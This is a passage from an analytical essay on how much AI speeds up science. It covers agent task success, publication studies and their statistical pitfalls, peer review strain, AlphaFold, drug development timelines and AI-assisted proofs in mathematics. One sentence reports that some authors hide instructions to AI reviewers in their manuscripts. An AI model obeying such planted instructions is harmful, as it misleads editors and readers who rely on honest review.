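OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a faster change across a wider range of work. These are the company's internal estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, not results of a trial:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
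|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The share of tasks that agents failed fell from 77% to 54% in the first group and from 87% to 65% in the second. At that pace, the share would halve every 14 to 17 months. In the earlier example of a lasting gain, the human-only share halved every five years, so continued progress at a third of the agents' recent pace would be enough to sustain such a gain.

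There are several reasons not to equate the two. If an agent completes half of its tasks and no one knows in advance which half, a person still has to check all of them. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The table leaves out longer projects, where agents failed in the tests above. And two points in time can't show whether the decline will continue until few human tasks are left.

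Better models do not yet match employees in ordinary office work either. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its index of general ability.

### An experiment on bottlenecks

Even perfect trials on separate tasks would not show how much each task holds back the others. That depends on σ, and the best direct estimate of σ comes from human teams. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring σ experimentally by varying the input to one research task at a time and observing how the result of the whole project changes.

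A trial needs far fewer teams if it changes the amount of one task by a large factor. In the earlier example of a laboratory with two equally important tasks, analysis and experiments, doubling analysis raises output 1.33-fold if σ = 1/2 and 1.41-fold if σ = 1. If the output of similar teams typically differs by a factor of two, a trial would need about 2,200 teams in each group to tell these two cases apart reliably. With a tenfold increase in analysis, about 25 teams in each group would be enough.

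Laboratories needn't wait for an AI that makes analysis ten times as productive. A team with its usual analysts and a tenth of the usual experiments has the same mix of inputs as a team with normal experiments and ten times the analysis. If output depends only on the mix and the overall scale, as in the formula, cutting experiments gives the same information. With a tenth of the usual experiments, output would be:

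| Elasticity of substitution | Output relative to normal |
|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.10 |
| σ = 1/2 | 0.18 |
| σ = 1 | 0.32 |
| σ infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.55 |

In practice a cut that deep might make some projects impossible, so a trial would need several smaller cuts as well.

Real tasks also differ in importance. If output falls only slightly when a task is cut back, other work may easily make up for the task, or the task may never have mattered much. The trial would have to restrict each task in turn to distinguish these explanations.

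The trial would also have to control whether people can switch tasks. If analysts with nothing to analyse start helping with experiments, the loss will look smaller and the estimate of σ will be too high. A second version could allow switching and measure how much it helps. In the earlier example where the human-only share halves every five years, switching doubles long-run growth if σ is 1/2.

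## Publication records of scientists who use AI

The trials in the previous section covered small groups over short periods. Publication databases cover millions of scientists doing their ordinary work over many years, so in principle they could show whether the benefit of AI keeps growing. But scientists choose whether to use AI, and papers vary in how much progress they represent.

### Productive scientists and AI adopters

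The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find papers that use AI, the team trained the language model BERT to recognise them from titles and abstracts. BERT flagged about 311,000 papers (0.75%), and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a test sample. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the results mainly concern AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies images.

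Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Those who start in junior roles lead their first project 1.37 years earlier.

Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, because they have more money, more data or more ambition. Also, if a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one AI paper, those who write many papers have more chances to qualify. Suppose half of all scientists write one paper and half write ten, and any paper has a 5% chance of using AI. Then 5% of the first group and 40% of the second count as AI users. The AI users average 9 papers and the others 4.5, even though AI has had no effect on anyone's output.

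Hao and colleagues also compared scientists who had similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The gain appears smaller when estimated from their figures on team size. AI papers have 5.6 authors on average and other papers 6.9, so if each author does the same amount of work, the same scientists can staff 24% more projects.

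### Output after the arrival of language models

A better design compares the same scientists before and after they adopt AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and used the differences in vocabulary to detect AI-assisted writing in later abstracts. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first flagged preprint onwards.

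Adopters' output rose by 36% relative to similar non-adopters on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The increase was largest, 43% to 89%, for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because AI saves them the most time when writing in English. A scientist who writes 60% more papers in the same working hours spends 37% less time on each.

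*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that the method would find an increase even if AI did nothing. A detector that flagged 20% of papers at random would be enough to produce one. The months before a scientist's first flag contain no flagged papers, and months without flagged papers tend to have few papers overall. If output varies randomly from month to month, it would average 20% below normal in the month before the first flag. Its later return to normal would look like a 25% rise.

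Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis with several meaningless flags. Their estimates correspond to roughly these increases in output:

| What marks a scientist as an adopter | Apparent increase |
|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in an abstract | 45% |
| Random flags | 35% |
| AI detector, applied before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

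They don't argue that AI has no effect on output, but the increases of 36 to 60% are no longer good evidence of an effect. Kusumegi and colleagues had themselves warned that the measured date of adoption might depend on output.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, do not estimate when each researcher started using AI. In a version from October 2026, they follow 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences and count peer-reviewed articles instead of preprints. They classify authors as AI-assisted writers if words typical of AI, such as "delve", became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022. They match each AI-assisted writer with an author who had a similar record before ChatGPT but showed no such change in wording. The AI-assisted writers published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more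 in 2024 and 72% more in 2025.

This is the closest thing in the publication data to a gain that keeps growing. But the classification may favour productive authors too. Suppose AI has no effect on output, nobody used the marker words before 2023, and the chance that a paper contains one rises from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 30% in 2025 as the words become fashionable. An author who happens to publish a lot in 2025 is then more likely to count as AI-assisted. If output varies randomly around 0.64 papers a year, the sample's average in 2022, AI-assisted writers would seem to publish 6% more in 2023, 40% more in 2024 and 84% more in 2025. Filimonovic and colleagues tried several other classifications, which gave increases of 52 to 88% for 2025, but they still inferred AI use from the same papers they were counting.

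Random assignment solves this problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a worldwide field experiment, researchers sent AI-generated feedback on randomly chosen preprints to their authors. Authors revised 4.4% of these preprints, compared with 3.9% of the others. The feedback increased revisions slightly, but this result doesn't show whether it led to more discoveries.

### Whether AI narrows research

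Even if scientists who use AI publish more, science gains less when their papers overlap. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range than batches of other papers, apparently because AI work is concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

They also found 22% less "follow-on engagement", meaning papers citing the same AI paper are less likely to cite each other. Some papers that did not cite each other had nearly identical topics, which suggests duplicated work and therefore a lower λ in the idea production function.

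The 4.6% figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for narrowing across whole fields in the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It shrank steadily in computer science, starting well before ChatGPT. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, until Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases about licences and author contributions, which had made papers look more alike.

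Other evidence suggests that scientists who use AI search more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cite more books and slightly younger, less-cited work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to greater novelty and more citations. Both results are correlations, and scientists who try new tools may also be more willing to try new topics.

### Why more papers need not mean faster progress

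Papers per AI user can rise without an increase in total papers. If journals publish a fixed number of articles and half of authors use AI, a 72% gap arises when AI users publish 26% more and everyone else publishes 26% less. Scientists can also raise their individual counts by adding each other as co-authors. Filimonovic and colleagues found 17% more co-authors among AI-assisted writers in 2025, though these writers also published 36% more solo-authored papers.

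Even when the total number of papers rises, discovery may not. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress was constant or slowing by most measures. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, call this the "production-progress paradox". They cite the study by Bloom and colleagues, as well as research on citations that found a roughly constant number of "disruptive" papers each year. In a survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from recent decades about as highly as older ones, despite the growth in research. The share of Nobel prizes that went to work from the preceding 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.

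Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the overproduction of papers is part of the cause. Universities reward scientists for publishing often, which favours safe projects. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so unusual ideas get lost in a large field and attention stays on work that is already famous. If AI increased the number of papers by 50% and important discoveries by 10%, a scientist who read as many papers as before, chosen at random, would come across 27% fewer important discoveries.

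AI can also spread errors. Kapoor and Narayanan report that mistakes in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before generative AI. Errors are especially harmful when many studies share them, as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) shows with a model in which AI makes research faster but its mistakes are correlated. If ten independent studies measure the same quantity and each has a typical error of 1, their average has a typical error of 0.32. The average of a hundred studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is less accurate, with a typical error of 0.46. In the model, AI use therefore increases knowledge up to a point and then reduces it. Mature fields reach that point sooner because they already have many studies.

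The measures of progress behind the paradox are open to dispute. Critics of the disruption measure say it may reflect changes in how scientists cite, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it classes AlphaFold as non-disruptive. Nobel committees may take longer to award prizes than they used to. Fort and colleagues' patent data, described earlier, contradict the idea that research has become less productive.

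A more basic objection is that the two trends would diverge even if no paper crowded out another. If β is above 0, research effort has to keep growing just to hold progress steady, and more effort produces more papers. Publishing less would then slow progress. Kapoor and Narayanan think harder problems explain only part of the slowdown, because new tools and fields keep creating easy questions. The trends alone can't settle this, because it depends on whether scientists still notice good new work as fields grow. AI could help with that, since the AI adopters Kusumegi and colleagues studied seem to look beyond the famous papers.

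### More projects, developed less thoroughly

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains why scientists will often use the time AI saves to write more papers instead of improving the ones they write. It uses a model from ecology that describes how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on. In the model, a scientist first spends time finding out how valuable a project is, then drops or develops it. Development consists of required work, such as figures and formatting, and optional work, such as extra experiments. Each month of optional work adds less than the one before, and the scientist moves on when another month would achieve more on a new project.

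For a simple example, let all projects be equally promising. Each takes two months of investigation and required work, and each month of optional work captures 63% of the value that remains. The best choices are:

| | Months per paper | Share of possible value captured | Papers per year (relative) | Total value per year (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.5 | 78% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI halves investigation and required work | 2.1 | 68% | 1.63 | 1.43 |
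| AI doubles the speed of optional work | 3.0 | 86% | 1.18 | 1.30 |

In the second row, the scientist spends less time on optional work than before, even though AI saves a month per paper. A new project now takes less time, so the scientist gives up more new work by polishing the old one. In the third row, papers become more thorough because AI makes the polishing itself more productive.

Duede and colleagues prove that these effects on thoroughness hold generally. When projects differ in value, AI that speeds up investigation also makes scientists choosier about what to publish, while AI that speeds up required work makes them less choosy. In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, Fletcher describes the first case from experience. With coding agents, setting up a project and seeing whether it looks promising takes almost no effort, but he has little more time to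 finish projects than before.

In this model, less thorough papers don't imply slower progress. Total value rises by 43% in the second row, compared with 40% if the scientist keeps the old standard. But the model leaves out the work of reading and checking papers. Readers have to get through 63% more papers to obtain 43% more value, so each paper is worth 12% less. If reading and checking are the bottleneck, progress could slow by 12%.

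So far, published articles show little sign of lower quality. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average standing of the journals where AI-assisted writers publish rose by about 1%. These writers' best placement each year improved by 5%, and their worst fell by 3%. People who publish more have a wider range of placements, which accounts for most of the fall in the worst placement but only part of the improvement in the best. However, published articles have passed peer review, so any decline should appear first among submissions.

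### Peer review as a human-only task

In journals that require people to review every paper, faster writing increases submissions but not the number of reviewers. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *More Versus Better* at the management journal *Organization Science*, where they serve on an AI task force. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared, mostly because of AI-generated text. Editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers.

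How much this slows down a journal depends on how easily editors can spot weak papers. Suppose 100 submissions each take an editor an hour to screen, and the 50 best each take reviewers another 20 hours, for a total of 1,100 hours. If editors can reject all 42 extra papers after an hour each, the workload rises by only 4%. If they have to send the usual half to reviewers, it rises by 42%.

Screening papers is becoming harder because editors can no longer rely on polished prose as a sign of merit. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Publication is, however, an imperfect measure of merit.

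In *Think differently*, Thiel (2026) disputes the pessimistic reading of the *Organization Science* data, which cover nearly 7,000 manuscripts and over 10,000 reviews. She argues that AI isn't the cause of every problem in academic publishing and could help remove old barriers. Her argument fits the large gains among authors who write in a second language, if those gains are real. Data from one management journal are also weak evidence about physics or medicine.

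Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the biggest AI conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Much of this growth probably comes from more people working on AI. The conference had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, about one per submission, so if each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four. Growth from new authors need not increase that load, because they can also become reviewers, but if every scientist writes 36% more papers, every scientist also has to review 36% more.

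Humans may not remain the only peer reviewers. More than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI involvement, and the AI conference AAAI tested AI reviews in its official process for 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the main constraint. AI can produce reviews with little effort, but authors can learn to get better reviews from AI without improving their research, and some have put hidden instructions to the AI reviewer in their manuscripts. Careful human checks of AI-generated papers are also making publishing slower and more expensive, according to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*.

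A review bottleneck doesn't necessarily hold up discovery, because physicists and computer scientists often build on preprints before formal review. But they still have to decide which preprints to trust, which takes time.

### What a lasting gain would look like

As with trials, a lasting gain would appear in publication data as an effect of AI that grows each year. Of these studies, only the one by Filimonovic and colleagues reports such growth. Its estimates imply that AI-assisted writers' output, relative to that of their matches, rose by about 20% a year. If papers measured research input and this growth continued across all of science, technology would grow about 6 percentage points a year faster at β = 3 and λ = 1.

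A one-time gain could produce the same figures because papers take time to appear. Suppose AI immediately lets scientists write 80% more papers, but only 25% of the articles published in 2023 come from work that could benefit, then 55% in 2024, 90% in 2025 and 98% in 2026. The effect would look like this:

| Year | Estimated by Filimonovic and colleagues | One-time gain of 80% with publication delays | Gain that grows by 20% a year |
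|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 2024 | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| 2025 | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| 2026 | | 78% | 107% |
| 2027 | | 80% | 149% |

Filimonovic and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of publication delays from the effects of wider AI use and growing familiarity with AI. Data for 2026 and 2027 could rule out the simple one-time gain, but only with a measure of AI use that doesn't depend on how much people publish, such as records of when universities gave staff access. The increase would also have to come from better AI, because an increase that came only from scientists learning to use the same tools would end once they had learned.

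The other studies provide less evidence about growth over time. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before the more capable reasoning models were released. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers received more citations in each of three eras of AI, which shows that the advantage persisted but not that it grew. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, while most other trends in scientific writing continued as before.

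Paper counts would still need support from measures of quality. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) proposes several signs that AI is expanding what science can do: formal checking and reviewer capacity rise along with submissions, correction and retraction rates stay stable for papers of the same age, and the range of topics does not shrink. If instead submissions outgrew checking, reviews took longer and citation errors multiplied, AI would mostly be inflating the number of manuscripts.

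Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't is also becoming harder. By August 2026, most biomedical publications showed signs of AI-assisted writing (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, 2026). In mathematics, the share of preprints whose authors disclose substantial use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Scientists who still avoid AI will soon be too unusual to serve as a comparison group, so future studies will have to compare people who use better and worse models, as METR did in its trial with two generations of Claude.

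## Evidence from protein science, drug development and mathematics

The task models predict that AI will speed up a field more when less of its work is physical. Protein science, drug development and mathematics differ widely in this respect, and AI already does some important work in all three.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, has named three conditions that make a scientific problem suitable for AI. As Agrawal and colleagues describe them, the problem must have too many possible answers to try one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Predicting a protein's shape meets all three, and so does much of mathematics, because a computer can check any proof written in a suitable language. Predicting how a new drug will affect a patient meets them less well, because the data come from slow and expensive trials.

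### What AlphaFold automated

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape helps explain what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. DNA sequencing reveals the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists found the shapes of roughly 130,000 proteins in about fifty years. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studies what happened when AI made finding a protein's shape almost free.

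In a contest held every two years, programs predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Until 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold2, averaged nearly 90 in 2020, making it about as accurate as an experiment. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021. A year later, it had put out more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. Determining 200 million structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion.

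Yet Hill and Stein's data, which run to early 2024, show no noticeable fall in the number of structures biologists determined by experiment or in papers about them. Many experimenters now use a predicted structure as a template, which saves them from building a model of the protein from scratch. AlphaFold therefore sped up part of the experimental work without replacing it. Hill and Stein add that some of this work may no longer be worth its cost, and may continue because tenured scientists prefer to go on doing what they trained for.

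Laboratories did adjust in other ways. Hill and Stein cite a 2024 study by Cavalli of academic laboratories that were trying to predict protein shapes when the first AlphaFold appeared. Those run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. Another study they cite, by Qian, finds that experimenters moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially those that few other researchers need, though Hill and Stein themselves see little sign of this.

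FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on* reports that laboratories using AlphaFold publish more new experimental structures. Since the total number of new structures has hardly changed, this may only mean that productive laboratories were quicker to adopt it. Yu, in a third study cited by Hill and Stein, did find that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use AlphaFold.

### What biologists did with the predictions

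Hill and Stein measure AlphaFold's effect on other research using a database of 570,000 proteins that biologists consider especially relevant. Only 8% of them had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. AlphaFold's predictions added little for these proteins, but were the first structures available for the other 92%. After 2021, basic research on the proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on those with one.

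One of the new papers is about fertilisation. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for sperm to fuse with them, but not how it recognised sperm. Her team used AlphaFold to identify Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. They proposed that it joins two other sperm proteins to bind to the egg, and confirmed this with experiments. The prediction saved them a long search but also led to new laboratory work.

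A relative rise of 15 to 40% need not mean that biology as a whole sped up. Suppose papers were split evenly between proteins with a new structure and the rest, and the total number of papers stayed the same. A relative rise of 25% would then mean 11% more papers about the first group and 11% fewer about the second. Biologists may still learn more, since there is probably more left to discover about neglected proteins, but the study is a better measure of which proteins biologists research than of how fast biology advances.

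Hill and Stein conclude that missing protein structures were probably a key bottleneck. That seems too strong for basic research. In the task models with σ below 1, research stops if one task produces nothing, but biologists had long published papers about proteins whose structure they didn't know. Knowing the structure makes such research easier, and a gain of 15 to 40% is plausible for a helpful but optional input.

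The effect was largest at the end of the period, which could reflect either a lasting gain or a one-time gain that arrived gradually because experiments and publication take years. DeepMind can release predicted structures for nearly all known proteins only once, and more accurate versions would probably add less.

For the gain to last, structure prediction would have to make further tasks possible for AI, and there are signs that it does. Enzyme designers can run AlphaFold on an amino acid chain that doesn't exist in nature and see its likely shape before making it. Drug developers can use a predicted shape to simulate which molecules might bind to a protein. In both cases AI replaces some trial and error, but researchers still have to make and test the enzyme or molecule in a laboratory.

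### From a protein to a drug

Hill and Stein have so far found no increase in early drug research on the proteins that gained a structure from AlphaFold. Many observers had expected AlphaFold to speed up drug development, because most drugs work by binding to a protein. The estimate is noisy, covers only three years and misses much of what companies do in private. Still, the result makes sense, because a structure alone doesn't show that a protein plays a part in a disease, and a company needs to know that before it looks for a molecule to block the protein.

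Hill and Stein divide drug development into four stages and put the usual total at 10 to 15 years. To see how much time AI could save, suppose that a particular drug takes 13 years, divided as follows:

| Stage | Work | Assumed length |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Show that a protein is involved in a disease | 2 years |
| Molecule | Find a molecule that binds to it, then improve it | 3 years |
| Animal studies | Test how the body processes the drug and whether it is toxic | 1 year |
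| Clinical trials and approval | Test safety and benefit in people | 7 years |

If AI made some stages instantaneous or faster, the total would be:

| Change | Total time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule instantaneous | 10 years | 23% |
| Target and molecule instantaneous | 8 years | 38% |
| Everything before clinical trials instantaneous | 7 years | 46% |
| Clinical trials and approval twice as fast, nothing else | 9.5 years | 27% |
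| Target and molecule instantaneous, trials and approval twice as fast | 4.5 years | 65% |

The lengths are only illustrative, and Oettl's estimate of more than ten years for clinical trials would make the savings smaller. Even if the whole process took 15 years, instant discovery would then save less than a third of that time. Hassabis has said that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. In the first table, that would remove most of the three years spent on the molecule but leave the other ten years unchanged.

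Shorter development is also a one-time gain unless it speeds up later research. If every drug takes 8 years instead of 13, patients get each new drug 5 years earlier. But once the change is complete, the number of new drugs per year is the same as before. It rises only if companies run more trials or more of their drugs succeed.

If one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, a company that can test only 20 drugs can expect two successes. If AI chose molecules that succeeded twice as often, the company could expect four, even if each trial took just as long. If AI instead produced ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the company could still test only 20 and expect two successes. The success rate of AI-designed drugs in trials is therefore more informative than how quickly AI designed them.

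### Whether AI could shorten trials

Dario Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Given the stage lengths above, a drug designed at the start of such a decade would take eight years to reach patients, and a second drug that built on the results of the first would take another eight. So for his forecast to hold in medicine, companies would have to test many more drugs at once or finish trials much faster.

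Faster trials are possible. Saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV, took about six years to develop instead of the usual 10 to 15, because regulators created a quicker review process during the AIDS epidemic. Trials of such drugs could also measure the amount of virus in patients' blood, which shows whether a drug is working sooner than survival does. AI might find similar early signs of success for other diseases. But researchers would first have to show that each sign reliably predicts whether patients get better, which requires following patients for a long time.

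Skipping trials altogether would require a model that predicts a drug's effects on the whole body. Hassabis's condition about data is hard to meet for such a model. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting, but the best data on how new drugs affect people come from the trials that the model would replace. AI is therefore more likely to shorten trials gradually than to make them unnecessary at once.

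Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists other delays in biomedical research that don't involve patients or drugs: grant decisions that take 12 to 18 months, ethics approvals, legal agreements between universities, and mice that have to age before they show a disease. He calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens it by less than 5%, or about three months in a five-year project. Cutting a 15-month wait for a grant to four weeks would save about 14 months.

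Blekhman's arithmetic is right about how soon a given project ends, but it can understate how many projects a laboratory completes, because scientists work on other things while they wait for a grant or for mice to grow old. Suppose that reading and analysis take up 5% of a project's calendar time but 30% of the hours people work on it. If AI did all of that work, the same people could run 1.43 times as many projects, given enough money and equipment, but each project would still take nearly five years.

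The startup Capable says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To reach that speed, the company also built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from the laboratory rather than from AI. The laboratory and the AI probably depend on each other, since a company has little reason to keep veterinarians on standby unless it has a steady supply of promising molecules.

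### How people and AI divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has no such delays, and AI took over its tasks very quickly in 2026. In February, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer called the subject "quite safe" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

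Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. The method relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

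In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's explanation of Claude's answer, which was that a sum of length X needs a chain of length √X. A sum of a million terms therefore needs a thousand links. Alpöge says that there were tens of steps as surprising as this one, that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

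Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing power he used, so it is hard to say how much his guidance mattered. An earlier attempt offers a partial comparison. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the same mathematical function. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and handed the checking to 60 copies of itself. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, people did little more than tell it to keep going and to "believe in itself".

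The later attempt succeeded with an expert's guidance. That suggests the expert helped, but Anthropic may also have used a better model or more computing power. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without the missing details.

OpenAI's results of October 2026 were much broader. On October 6 the company released 722 AI-generated papers, which The Indian Express' *Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee* describes as 372 families of results. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers. One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone to the full version.

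The Riemann proof at least has a human author whom other mathematicians can question. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who advises a large preprint server, suggested treating OpenAI's papers like a notebook left by a mathematician who has died. The results may be correct and valuable, but readers have to work out their meaning themselves.

### Checking, understanding and using proofs

Checking results limits progress in other fields, but in mathematics computers now do much of it. Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small core program checks each step against the basic rules of logic, and several independently written versions of that program exist, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all. The organisation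 that develops Lean confirmed the proof a day after its release.

Lean confirms only that the proof establishes whatever the file states, so people still have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the statement takes far less work than reading the proof, which removes a limit discussed earlier, where a scientist needs days to check every paper an AI agent produces.

AI is also taking over the translation of older proofs into Lean. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an Anthropic model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with only occasional guidance. Anthropic had expected the work to take years.

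Understanding is slower. When Alpöge asked Claude to write the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an unreadable "travesty". The proof secures the many theorems that already depended on the hypothesis, but mathematicians had long assumed it was true, and people mostly hoped a proof would provide a new method or an explanation. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it.

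That may change soon. Within days, one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is less than 1/200 of its original length, and AI could help people shorten and explain it further.

Mathematics may be able to progress without people understanding each proof. Commenting on the Fermat translation, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says AI-written Lean proofs are now robust enough to build on. An AI model can use a theorem in Lean without anyone having read its proof, so human understanding doesn't limit how many theorems AI can prove, though it still limits what mathematicians learn.

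### Assistance or replacement

Whether AI assists or replaces mathematicians depends on what counts as the product of research. If the product is proved theorems, AI already does nearly all the work on some of them, and humans mainly choose the problem. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians at their current work very soon. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in the summer for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. But many of them expected AI to keep complementing their work, and they pointed out that solving problems is only one goal of mathematics.

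If the product of mathematics is human understanding, AI can't replace people completely, because each person has to understand a proof for themselves. Suppose mathematicians spend half their time finding proofs and half studying other people's. If AI found every proof, they could spend twice as many hours studying, but they would understand at most twice as much unless AI also made proofs easier to follow. Good explanations might therefore add more to human understanding than many more theorems would.

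The supply of people who do this work could shrink. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. Of these, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said it had risen, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, a Hindi news report on the survey. About three quarters expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent post, and about as many felt less motivated to do research.

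Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Those who reported a lower chance of staying had not necessarily decided to leave. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, which may have changed many minds.

Some respondents feared that universities would buy AI instead of funding people. One compared $2,000 of AI use with a $40,000 postdoctoral grant. Another asked professors to keep giving students small, tedious problems even if AI could solve them, because students learn from them. If young mathematicians leave or never get this practice, fewer people will be able to choose good problems and explain AI's proofs. In the task models, the human limit on research is proportional to the number of researchers, so losing a third of them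 would lower it by a third.

### A lasting rate or a stock of old problems

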